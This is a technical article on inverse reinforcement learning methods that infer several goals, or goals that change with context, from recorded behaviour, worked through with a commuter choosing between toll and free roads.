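# Multiple-intention and context-conditional inverse reinforcement learning

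## What does it mean to infer values that change with the situation?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent values from its recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward written by a programmer and searching for behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem in 2000, partly to model human and animal learning and partly to give artificial agents a reward to work from. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) point out that even a slight change in the environment can make copied behaviour useless, while the reward behind it still applies. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, in which Google Maps engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model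 of route preferences to 110 million trips, and the quality of recommended routes rose by 16 to 24%.

The standard formulation assumes that one fixed reward function produced all the data, which fits people poorly. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who wants to reach the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. Multiple-intention IRL assumes that several reward functions, called intentions, produced the data, and tries to recover each one. Context-conditional IRL makes the reward depend on the situation, or context, which the analyst may or may not be able to observe. Both aim to infer situational values, meaning rewards that take the same form whenever the same kind of situation recurs.

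### From behaviour to a reward

Most IRL methods describe the agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of someone acting step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. It has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. Transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation:

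$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big[\max_{b \in A} Q(s',b)\Big]\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

An agent that always took the action with the highest $Q$ would do the same thing every time it met the same state, ties aside. Real people don't. Many methods therefore use a Boltzmann policy, under which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes still happen:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

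The number $\beta$ controls how closely choice follows value. At zero the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the best action wins almost every time. For any two actions the formula reduces to

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,[\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\,].$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing $a$ over $a'$, which is zero when the two are equally likely and positive when the agent is more likely to choose $a$. Choices therefore reveal only differences in value, not absolute levels. They also don't determine the scale of those differences, since doubling $\beta$ and halving every $Q$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The examples below set $\beta$ to 1.

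Researchers disagree about where the randomness in an agent's choices comes from. Rawat and Rust describe an econometric tradition in which the agent chooses optimally, based partly on things the analyst cannot see. Bayesian IRL treats the randomness as error in optimising, and maximum-entropy IRL builds a preference for randomness into the objective. (The econometric and maximum-entropy versions also replace the maximum in the equation for $Q$ with a smooth average over later choices.) The econometric view bears directly on changing values, because a hidden context is something the agent sees and the analyst does not. But the usual econometric model draws a fresh shock at every step, independent of the last one given the state, whereas a hidden context such as running late lasts the whole journey. Only this persistence gives an analyst any hope of telling a hidden context from noise.

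To infer the reward, the analyst usually writes it as a weighted sum of known features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, and looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the demonstrations most probable. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the agent's actions in them. For $N$ demonstrations the log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_{it} \mid s_{it}).$$

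The algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues starts from random weights, solves for $Q$, computes the policy and its likelihood, moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the likelihood, and repeats. They illustrate it with a single short path across a 5-by-5 grid that misses all the puddles in the middle. The weights that make this path most likely give the goal the highest reward and puddles a lower reward than dry ground. But many paths are equally short, so the walker may have missed the puddles by luck. Maximum likelihood favours the explanation that the walker meant to avoid them, and one demonstration isn't enough to check whether that is right.

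More data would settle the question about the puddles, but some ambiguity would remain. Adding to any reward a bonus for entering certain states and a matching penalty for leaving them doesn't change behaviour in that environment. Rawat and Rust stress that rewards that fitted equally well can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

### A commuter with two kinds of morning

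Take a commuter who chooses each morning between a fast toll road and a slow free one. The commuter is running late on 40% of mornings and then takes the fast road with probability 0.9. On the other mornings the probability is 0.2. Overall use of the fast road is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48.$$

An analyst who fits a single reward to these choices gets log-odds of $\log(0.48/0.52)$, about −0.08, so the commuter looks almost indifferent between the roads. If the analyst splits the mornings by lateness, the log-odds are about 2.20 on late days and −1.39 on the rest, which indicates clear preferences in opposite directions.

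The pooled fit is slightly against the fast road, even though the average log-odds, weighted by how often each kind of morning occurs, are slightly in favour of it, at about +0.05. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives a sharper example of the same problem, a four-state world in which a hidden context determines where actions lead. An analyst who works from the average world can rank two of the states in the wrong order. The context in this example changes the dynamics but not what the agent wants, so a change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a change in values.

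Recording lateness also greatly improves the fit. Over 100 mornings, the expected log-likelihood rises from about −69 with the single reward to about −43 with the two-context model.

### Three readings of the same choices

The commuter can be described as having two rewards, one for late mornings and one for ordinary mornings, and switching between them. The commuter can also be described as having a single reward that includes a feature for lateness. If $\ell = 1$ on a late morning and 0 otherwise, the log-odds of taking the fast road are $-1.39 + 3.58\,\ell$, which gives the same two numbers as the two-reward description with the same number of parameters. A third description is that the commuter has one reward, is nearly indifferent between the roads, and everything else is noise.

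*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) illustrates the difference between several rewards and a single richer one with guests choosing from a fruit basket. Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and, after that, prefers a larger one. She looks inconsistent to anyone who records only fruit sizes, but her concerns never change; one of them depends on what else is in the basket. Weak-willed William behaves like Pauline unless the basket contains something covered in chocolate, in which case he forgets politeness and takes the largest fruit. For William, the context changes which properties matter. Dietrich and List also note that the same choice rule can be described either as changing preferences over fixed options or as fixed preferences over options that the agent perceives differently in different contexts. Relabelling the options is enough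 to turn one description into the other, so any disagreement between them must concern something other than the choices already recorded.

The noise explanation is easier to test, at least when lateness is recorded. A change in $\beta$ can strengthen or weaken a preference but can't reverse it, so it can't explain why 2.20 and −1.39 have opposite signs. If the commuter had taken the fast road on 60% of ordinary mornings instead of 20%, a single preference followed less carefully on some days would fit just as well.

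The choice of reading matters because the readings predict different behavior when circumstances change. If the employer moves the start of work so that the commuter runs late on only 10% of mornings, the single noisy reward still predicts 48% use of the fast road, while either reading that takes account of lateness predicts 27%. If the mornings stay as they were but the toll rises by an amount worth one unit of reward, the single noisy reward predicts 25% use and the context-dependent readings predict 36%, because a commuter in a hurry usually still pays the toll.

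To distinguish several rewards from one reward with a lateness feature, we need situations in between, and real toll roads provide some. In *The Value of Urgency*, Bento, Roth and Waxman (2020) studied drivers who paid to enter fast lanes on a Los Angeles freeway. The average morning toll was $3.73 for a saving of 4.30 minutes, or about $52 an hour, while their estimate of the ordinary value of time is $8.19 an hour. They explain the gap with a single cost function that includes a cost for each minute of travel, each minute early and each minute late, plus a fixed penalty for being late at all. They estimate that the fixed penalty accounts for 87% of what drivers are willing to pay.

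Under that cost function, a driver who could arrive on time by taking the fast lane pays to avoid the penalty. A driver who will be late either way can't avoid it and should pay only for the minutes saved. A separate late-morning reward that only adds value to the fast lane predicts the same payment from both drivers. Bento and colleagues had only the tolls, times and entry points of drivers who chose to pay, so the penalty is their interpretation of a constant in a regression. That constant changes over the morning in step with common starting times, which supports the interpretation but doesn't prove it.

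Dietrich and List state a condition under which prediction in a new context is safe. The explanation that fitted the old contexts must carry over to the new one, with the same features of the situation determining what the agent cares about. This is an assumption of stability, and past choices alone cannot guarantee it. (Later sections take up what behaviour can prove about the competing readings.)

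### Where the variation sits, and who can see it

Values may differ between people, between one person's episodes, or within a single episode. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treat one expert on different tasks and different experts on the same task within one statistical framework. The two cases share much of their mathematics but lead to different conclusions. If we collect one trip from each of a thousand commuters, the fast road's share will be 48% whether two-fifths of them are always in a hurry or all of them are in a hurry two-fifths of the time. Only repeated trips by the same people can distinguish a stable difference in taste from a value that depends on the situation. As an example of change within an episode, Arora and Doshi mention drivers in the rightmost lane of a freeway, whose style differs before, at and after the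 junction with a merging lane.

The analyst may also know the context or have to infer it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019), the context is a known list of facts, such as a patient's age and weight, and the task is to learn how those facts map onto the reward that guides the treating doctor. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) covers an intermediate case, in which each state belongs to a context that fixes the agent's order of priorities. The rewards are known, and if the map from states to contexts is missing, a Bayesian procedure infers it from a few demonstrations.

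The commuter's values are much harder to infer when the context is hidden. If each morning yields one choice and nobody records whether the commuter is late, the data are independent choices with probability 0.48, and two contexts fit no better than one. Suppose instead that the same choice comes up at three points on each trip. All three choices would agree on about 25% of mornings under a single noisy reward but on 60% under two contexts, so the extra agreement within trips reveals the hidden context.

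Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the usual way to exploit such clumping. The analyst fixes $K$, the number of intentions, and starts with a guess at each one's weights $\theta_j$ and share $\rho_j$. The expectation step computes the probability that demonstration $i$ came from intention $j$:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_t \pi_{\theta_j}(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k \prod_t \pi_{\theta_k}(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}.$$

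Under the commuter's true parameters, a morning with three fast choices has a 98% probability of being a late one, compared with 63% for two fast choices and 4% for one. The maximisation step sets each share $\rho_j$ to the average of $z_{ij}$ over the demonstrations and refits each reward by ordinary IRL, weighting each demonstration by $z_{ij}$. The two steps alternate until the estimates settle.

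EM will return $K$ rewards whether or not the commuter has $K$ distinct intentions, so every method in the field faces two questions. The first is whether the recovered rewards are stable, for example whether a late-morning reward fitted in March still describes late mornings in June, on another road or at another toll. The second is how many contexts a dataset can support. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports experiments in which it matters that the number of intentions is inferred rather than set too low or too high. At the extreme, an analyst could give every morning its own reward and reproduce every choice. Dietrich and List describe the equivalent move in choice theory, where a property as specific as "this option in this context" lets the theorist rationalise any behaviour, and they do not accept this as an explanation.

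## How are whole demonstrations sorted by the goal behind them?

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues group demonstrations by goal and infer each group's reward at the same time, which lets them combine the evidence from demonstrations that share a goal. If they instead inferred a reward from each demonstration and then grouped similar rewards, the groups would be less reliable, because one demonstration rarely holds enough evidence about its goal. The single path that missed the puddles, for example, may have done so partly by chance, and groups based on such inferences would reflect chance as well as goals.

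### Sorting and fitting in turns

Their algorithm assumes that each trajectory follows one of $K$ intentions from start to finish. It begins with random shares and reward weights for the $K$ groups. The expectation step solves the planning problem under each group's reward and uses the resulting policies to compute $z_{ij}$, also known as group $j$'s responsibility for trajectory $i$. For the commuter, each fast choice multiplies the odds of a late morning by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, and each slow choice divides them by 8. Because these factors multiply, a long trajectory usually ends up almost entirely in one group. A choice that is equally likely under every intention does not affect the sorting.

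The maximisation step looks for the shares and rewards that maximise

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_{ij}\log\rho_j \;+\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_{ij}\log \Pr(\xi_i \mid \theta_j),$$

where $\xi_i$ is the $i$-th trajectory. The shares appear only in the first sum and the rewards only in the second, which splits again into one piece per group. That is why the algorithm can update each share and each reward separately. A method built for one reward therefore needs only a weight on each trajectory to serve for many.

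Suppose an analyst has three choices from each of the commuter's mornings, in exactly the proportions the true probabilities imply, and starts with a poor guess of two equally common groups that take the fast road with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Under this guess, a morning of three fast choices belongs to the first group with probability 0.77. One round of refitting moves the two probabilities to about 0.66 and 0.31, a second to about 0.75 and 0.22, and further rounds slowly approach the true 0.9 and 0.2. If both groups had started at 0.48, each group's responsibility for every morning would have equalled its share, and the estimates would never have moved. EM can't lower the likelihood between rounds, but it can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and which solution it reaches depends on the starting guess.

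### Acting on a new trajectory

Once the groups exist, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a new trajectory $\xi$ came from each of them. A learner that wants to act on the new demonstrator's behalf may still be unsure which goal applies. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues let $f_\pi(s,a)$ be the weighted fraction of time that a policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a policy is then a sum of rewards weighted by $f_\pi$, and the order of summation doesn't matter:

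$$\sum_j \Pr(\theta_j \mid \xi)\sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a)\, r_{\theta_j}(s,a) \;=\; \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a)\Big[\sum_j \Pr(\theta_j \mid \xi)\, r_{\theta_j}(s,a)\Big].$$

The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the best policy for the averaged reward in square brackets. The learner averages the group rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and solves one planning problem. After the commuter makes one fast choice, the probability of a late morning is 0.75, and the averaged reward is higher for the fast road by 1.30. After one slow choice, the probability of a late morning is 0.08, and the averaged reward is higher for the free road by 1.11.

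The average depends on the scale of each reward, which choices alone don't determine. In the commuter's case, the toll road has the higher average reward once the probability of lateness passes 39%, rather than 50%, because the fitted preference is stronger on late mornings. That threshold is right if more is at stake on those mornings, but wrong if the commuter merely chooses more carefully when late. The recorded choices fit both explanations equally well.

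### Puddles and bad drivers

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the sorting on 12 trajectories from the 5-by-5 puddle grid, five from an expert who always avoids the puddles and seven from an expert who ignores them. They set $K$ to 5, more than the two experts required, and ran ten rounds of EM. This produced two distinct policies and three copies, which the researchers matched to the experts by hand. The clear-cut paths went to the right groups. One path from the expert who ignores puddles could have come from either, and after the first round the algorithm gave it a probability of 0.3 of belonging to the other expert. Splitting the probability is correct for this path, since someone who ignores puddles will sometimes miss them.

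The spare groups did no harm in this experiment, but an analyst had to recognise them as copies. That is easy with two sharply different goals on a tiny grid. With noisier data, the copies would differ slightly, and an analyst could mistake them for separate intentions.

The other test used a simulated three-lane highway with an off-road strip on each side. The car drove at constant speed among oncoming traffic and could move left, move right or stay in its lane. A human imitated four drivers: "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, "Demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road, and "Nasty" hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. The recordings lasted between ten seconds and two minutes. $K$ was 6.

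The researchers then showed the learner a new trajectory by Student and scored its driving by Student's reward. It did better than a learner that saw only the new trajectory, and better than one that pooled all the recordings as if they shared one goal. The pooled learner had difficulty because two of the four styles seek collisions and two avoid them, so much of the evidence about collisions cancels out. The researchers also ran the same sorting loop with seven different methods of fitting a reward or policy, and the two that maximise likelihood did best. Because one person was following instructions to drive with different goals, these results don't show whether ordinary driving falls into groups.

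### Rewards from a shared source

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give every demonstration its own reward, so they don't need $K$. All the rewards come from one shared distribution, which the analyst infers along with them. The other demonstrations can then help estimate the reward behind a short one. If most demonstrators care about reaching the goal, that becomes the starting assumption for one who left only a few steps of data. In one version, the rewards are non-negative and sum to one over the states, which fixes their scale and so separates what a demonstrator wants from how carefully they choose.

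In their simulations, each task had a single 50-step demonstration. The advantage of the shared distribution grew with the number of tasks, while a method that assumed one common reward slowly got worse. The test favoured the shared-distribution method, because the simulated rewards came from the same kind of hierarchy that it assumes. But this method doesn't sort demonstrations by goal. If the shared distribution has a single peak, it will pull the estimated rewards for the commuter's mornings towards indifference between the goals, which fits none of the actual mornings.

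A year later, Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, brought groups back without fixing their number. They used a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups and makes large groups more likely to attract new members. Take one of $M$ demonstrations out of its group and let $n_j$ be the number of the others in group $j$. Before anyone looks at its actions, the demonstration's chances are

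$$\Pr(\text{join group } j) = \frac{n_j}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad \Pr(\text{open a new group}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}.$$

The concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how likely a demonstration is to start a new group. If 99 of 100 demonstrations are already split into groups of 60 and 39, and $\alpha = 1$, the remaining one has a 60% chance of joining the first group, a 39% chance of joining the second and a 1% chance of starting a new one.

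The actions come in at the next step. The algorithm proposes a group for the demonstration according to these chances, and if the group is new, it draws a reward for it at random from the prior. It accepts the move with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(\xi \mid r_{\text{proposed}})}{P(\xi \mid r_{\text{current}})}\right\}.$$

A new group is therefore likely to open only if a randomly drawn reward explains the demonstration at least about as well as the current group's reward. The algorithm rejects most proposals, but it makes a great many. After relabelling the demonstrations, it moves each group's reward a small step towards higher posterior probability, adds random noise, accepts or rejects the result, and starts again. The output is a large sample of possible groupings, each with its own number of groups, which may differ from the true number.

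The Dirichlet process also changes how a learner treats a new trajectory. The posterior average includes the reward of each existing group, weighted by the group's size, and an extra reward fitted to the new trajectory alone, with weight $\alpha$. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of the trajectory under that reward. The learner therefore no longer has to represent a new goal as a blend of old ones. However, the approximation favours new goals, because the extra reward is evaluated on the same trajectory it was fitted to.

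### When sorting does worse than not sorting

Choi and Kim compared their method with EM and with a baseline that infers a reward from each trajectory separately. They measured the value lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. On an 8-by-8 grid with three true rewards, grouping hardly helped when there were few trajectories, because the groups were unreliable. It helped more with more trajectories, and the Dirichlet process beat EM whether $K$ was 3, 6 or 9.

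In their highway simulation, three drivers each supplied three 40-step trajectories. Fitting every trajectory separately gave an average loss of 0.52, while EM with $K$ at the true value of 3 gave 4.53. EM got stuck in poor solutions that used only 2.2 groups on average, so it assigned some drivers another driver's reward. Raising $K$ to 6 cut the loss to 0.89, because extra groups give EM more chances to start near each true one. The Dirichlet process had the lowest loss of the four, about 0.35, but this improvement over the separate fits was small compared with the increase in loss when EM grouped the trajectories badly.

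The last test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with three trajectories from each of four players: an expert who collects coins and kills enemies, a coin collector who avoids killing, an enemy killer who avoids coins, and a player who does neither and hurries to the end. The method found five groups. Choi and Kim count one error, a coin collector's trajectory that was grouped with the expert's. But the method also split the enemy killer's trajectories into two groups, one with only a single trajectory. Both groups had the highest possible reward for killing enemies, but they differed in the penalty for collecting coins, at −1.00 and −0.42. Simulated players acting on the two rewards collected nearly the same number of coins on average, 7.55 and 7.85, though one killed more enemies than the other. The fifth group looks more like variation within one player's style than a fifth goal. EM did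 worse even after 100 restarts, and mixed trajectories from different players.

### Better starting points

*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) addresses EM's dependence on its starting point. It adds up the reward features along each trajectory, giving later steps less weight, and clusters the totals with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. It then gives each cluster a starting reward, either the cluster's average feature total or a reward fitted with IRL, and runs EM from there.

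They prove a bound on how far this start is from a point where EM would stop. If the clustering misplaces a fraction $\delta$ of the trajectories in each cluster, the total change in a trajectory's responsibilities in the next round, averaged over trajectories, is at most

$$2\delta + (1-\delta)\,\frac{2(K-1)}{B + K - 1},$$

where $B$ grows exponentially with the gap between the clusters. With a wide gap only the $2\delta$ remains. The bound concerns whether EM has settled, and a settled solution can still be wrong. What makes it right here is the assumption that different goals leave clearly different feature totals and that k-means mostly separates them.

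The experiments ran on ElementWorld, a grid that wraps around sideways, where the agent must get from the bottom row to the top through lanes of different materials. Each intention prefers one material, which costs 1 per step while the others cost 10. There were three intentions and 100 demonstrations, and the researchers repeated everything on 100 random maps. Lower numbers are better in every column:

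| How EM started | Rounds of EM | Held-out negative log-likelihood | Error in the labels | Loss from wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, with a full IRL fit | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, with average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| At random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True labels supplied (no EM) | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Clustering first cut the label error by about three-quarters and the loss from wrong rewards by 45%, and matched what the researchers got by supplying the true labels. The held-out likelihood improved by only 2%, well within the uncertainty of the estimates. This matters a great deal for the use of these methods on people and animals, where nobody knows the true labels or rewards. Of the last three columns, an analyst with real data can compute only the likelihood, and the likelihood barely distinguishes the good solutions from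 the bad. (Snoswell and colleagues also ran the method on taxi routes from Porto, where no true rewards exist to compare with.)

### Doing without a model of the environment

All the methods so far need the transition probabilities, because they must predict what a demonstrator with a given reward would do. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, avoid this requirement. They first fit a policy directly to each agent's recorded actions. If that policy is the best available for the agent's true reward, a small change to its parameters can't raise the expected return, so the gradient of the return must be zero. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights $\omega$, the gradient is a matrix times $\omega$. They estimate the matrix from the trajectories, then look for weights that make the product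 zero.

With finite data, no weights will make the gradient exactly zero. The method therefore adjusts the entries of the matrix, allowing larger changes to uncertain entries than to well-measured ones. The size of the adjustment that a given $\omega$ requires yields a likelihood, which replaces the planning-based one in EM. A zero gradient is necessary but not sufficient for the policy to be optimal, so the method assumes that the demonstrators are good at what they do.

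It also gives all of one agent's trajectories the same label, so the analyst has to know who produced each trajectory. This suits lasting differences between people, but the method cannot detect that one commuter has different goals on different mornings unless the analyst enters each morning as a separate agent.

On a continuous version of the puddle grid, Ramponi and colleagues simulated one agent who ignored puddles and three who avoided them by different routes, one going up first, one going down and one choosing at random. Their method grouped the three avoiders together more accurately than the 2011 algorithm did, and took 1 to 2 seconds rather than 60 to 93. The demonstrations of the agent who went up first weren't enough on their own to recover the right reward, but they were enough when combined with those of the agent who went down. An agent seen taking only one route might care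 about the route or about the puddles, and seeing a second route to the same end helps to show which.

The researchers also applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts to study what makes a user repost a message. When they sorted the accounts into three groups, one group contained a bot, a company and two human-resources managers, all of which put most of their weight on a post's popularity. These four plausibly form a commercial cluster, but the researchers chose the number of groups and interpreted them afterwards. They also had to assume that each user saw any given post with probability 0.01.

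### Missing features and richer rewards

Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combined EM with clustering that adds groups as needed, and saved computation by not solving every IRL problem completely in each round. They also remark that separate clusters may be a sign that the analyst left out a feature, just as leaving out the commuter's lateness makes one commuter look like two. A better model that included the feature could account for all the demonstrations.

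A related problem arises when the features are complete but the reward isn't a weighted sum of them. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the sum with a neural network. A large part of the network, shared by all intentions, turns the raw features into more useful ones, and a small part for each intention turns these into a reward. The method adds intentions by the Dirichlet-process rule, and each new one needs only its own small part. In one test world, each cell has one of two colours. The reward depends on whether exactly four or exactly five cells in the surrounding 3-by-3 block have the first colour, which no weighted sum of the individual colours can express.

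The network lost less value there than EM or the Dirichlet process with linear rewards, and it kept this advantage on freshly randomised maps. The transfer matters more than a good fit on the original map because it shows that the network had learnt something about the colours, not just where the demonstrators went. But much of the lead over the older methods probably comes from using a network, since those methods couldn't represent the true rewards. A fairer test of inferring $K$ compares the adaptive versions with the same network when $K$ is fixed at 2 or 5 and the true number of intentions ranges from one to six. The fixed versions got worse when their number was wrong. The adaptive versions were less affected, but they needed a suitable concentration parameter. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, and larger ones produced more intentions and worse imitation.

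### Demonstrations that share a road

Different goals often call for the same actions. For example, three drivers bound for different exits use the same stretch of road until the first exit. Trajectory-level EM handles this fairly well, because the shared stretch is about equally probable under each goal and so hardly affects the responsibilities, which depend mainly on where each driver turns off. If a recording ends before the turn-off, the responsibilities stay close to the groups' shares, as they should.

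Methods for large problems without a known model have more trouble. InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL, two equivalent methods from 2017, train a policy to imitate the demonstrators while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell imitations from real demonstrations. The policy earns reward for fooling the discriminator, plus a bonus for actions that make its intention easy to recognise. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022), in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, show that this bonus penalises shared actions. If $n$ intentions share an action, even a perfect observer can give each only a probability of $1/n$, and the reward falls by $\lambda \log n$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. On the shared road, with three exits, the penalty is about $1.1\lambda$ even when the policy drives exactly as the demonstrators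 did.

Their alternative, EM-GAIL, removes the penalty. It keeps a separate discriminator for each intention and weights the demonstrations by estimated responsibilities, as in EM. They tested it on simulated robots with up to four intentions, such as an arm reaching for one of four balls, and gave the algorithms the true number of intentions. With two balls, both approaches labelled nearly all the demonstrated actions correctly. With four, EM-GAIL labelled 96.8% correctly and the older approach 52.4%. In a driving task with two destinations, the older approach performed well until the two routes were very close together and then got worse, while EM-GAIL hardly changed.

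EM-GAIL's reward is less informative than the rewards the earlier methods recover, because it scores how closely an action resembles what the demonstrators do. It can train a good imitator, but once the imitation is perfect, every action the demonstrators take gets the same score, so the reward no longer ranks those actions by how much the demonstrator values them. EM-GAIL also labels single state-action pairs rather than whole trajectories, so the inferred goal may jump from one step to the next. A trajectory-level label has the opposite limitation, since it stays fixed even when the driver changes destination halfway.

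## How can a model detect a change of goal partway through a demonstration?

Suppose that at six junctions on one trip, the commuter takes the fast road three times and then the slow road three times, perhaps after learning halfway that the meeting was off. With the probabilities used so far, a model with one label for the whole trip gives an 11% chance that the commuter was running late, so the reward for ordinary mornings has to account for three fast choices made in a hurry. A model that labelled each choice separately would treat every slip as a change of goal.

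In switching models, the intention can change at any step or carry over from the previous one. The analyst estimates both the rewards and how often the intention changes.

### A hidden chain of intentions

Let $h_t$ be the intention at step $t$, which the analyst never sees. A hidden Markov model describes it with starting shares $\rho_i$ and a transition matrix $\Lambda$. The entry $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the probability that an agent with intention $i$ at one step has intention $j$ at the next. Each intention has its own reward $r_i$ and a Boltzmann policy $\pi_i$ that follows from it. Leaving out the environment's own transition probabilities, which don't depend on the intentions, the probability of a trajectory together with one particular sequence of intentions is

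$$\rho_{h_0}\,\pi_{h_0}(a_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Lambda_{h_{t-1}h_t}\,\pi_{h_t}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If the commuter keeps the same intention with probability 0.9 at each junction, an intention lasts ten junctions on average. If that probability is 1, the intention never changes, and the model assigns each whole trajectory to a single intention. If every row of the transition matrix $\Lambda$ is the same, the current intention carries no information about the next one, and the model labels each choice separately.

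The construction makes two strong assumptions about the agent. First, switching has no memory, so an intention that has lasted fifty steps is as likely to end as one that has lasted two. Second, the agent plans as if its current goal were permanent, because the model computes each $\pi_i$ from $r_i$ alone. A driver breaks the second assumption by stopping for fuel on the way to the store because a trip to the airport comes next. The model would have to treat the stop as part of wanting to reach the store, as a separate intention, or as a mistake.

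Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) built on this construction in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* with a method called hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL). They also describe its predecessors. Bayesian methods from around 2012 divided trajectories into segments and put a Dirichlet process over the segments' rewards. But that prior did little to favour keeping the same reward, and the models tended to create duplicate intentions and jump rapidly between them. In 2014 Surana and Srivastava introduced a "sticky" version that gives extra probability to keeping the current intention, but it requires heavy computation even for moderate problems. In 2015 Nguyen, Low and Jaillet extended the 2011 EM algorithm to "locally consistent" rewards, each governing a stretch of a trajectory, in a restricted class of environments where planning is mathematically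 simple.

### Judging each step by the whole trip

With two intentions and six choices there are 64 possible sequences of intentions. With 500 steps there are far too many to list. HIQL uses the forward-backward algorithm, which gets the same answer from two passes along the trajectory. The forward pass computes $F_t(j)$, the probability of everything up to step $t$ together with intention $j$ at that step:

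$$F_0(j)=\rho_j\,\pi_j(a_0\mid s_0),\qquad F_t(j)=\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_i F_{t-1}(i)\,\Lambda_{ij}.$$

The backward pass starts from the end and computes $B_t(i)$, the probability of all the later actions given intention $i$ at step $t$:

$$B_n(i)=1,\qquad B_t(i)=\sum_j \Lambda_{ij}\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,B_{t+1}(j).$$

Multiplying the two and normalising gives the probability of each intention at each step. A similar product gives the probability of each pair of successive intentions:

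$$w_t(i)=\frac{F_t(i)\,B_t(i)}{\sum_k F_t(k)\,B_t(k)},\qquad w_t(i,j)=\frac{F_{t-1}(i)\,\Lambda_{ij}\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)\,B_t(j)}{\sum_k F_n(k)}.$$

For the commuter's six choices, with a 10% chance of switching at each junction, the probability of being in a hurry develops as follows:

| | Fast | Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the choices so far | 75% | 91% | 96% | 45% | 9% | 3% |
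| Using the whole trip | 87% | 87% | 74% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

After the fourth choice, the evidence is nearly even, since one slow choice could be a slip. The next two choices are also slow, which lowers the probability that the commuter was in a hurry at the fourth junction to 10%. If the commuter had gone back to the fast road for the last two junctions, that probability would have been 82%, and the model would have treated the fourth choice as a slip.

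The model assigns a 64% probability to a change of goal between the third and fourth junctions, 14% to a change one junction earlier, and 8% to a change one junction later. This sequence of choices is about six times as probable under the switching model as under the whole-trip model.

### Updating the switches and the rewards

The EM updates come from taking the logarithm of the joint probability, which turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the unknown intentions:

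$$\sum_i w_0(i)\log\rho_i+\sum_{t\ge1}\sum_{i,j}w_t(i,j)\log\Lambda_{ij}+\sum_{t}\sum_i w_t(i)\log\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t).$$

With several trajectories, the analyst sums this expression over all of them. The algorithm can maximise each part separately, as in the whole-trajectory version.

For the transition matrix, the entries in each row must sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one entry of a row to another can't raise the total, which requires $\sum_t w_t(i,j)/\Lambda_{ij}$ to be the same for every $j$. The entries of the row must therefore be proportional to the expected number of moves from $i$ to $j$:

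$$\Lambda_{ij}\leftarrow\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t(i,j)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_{t-1}(i)}.$$

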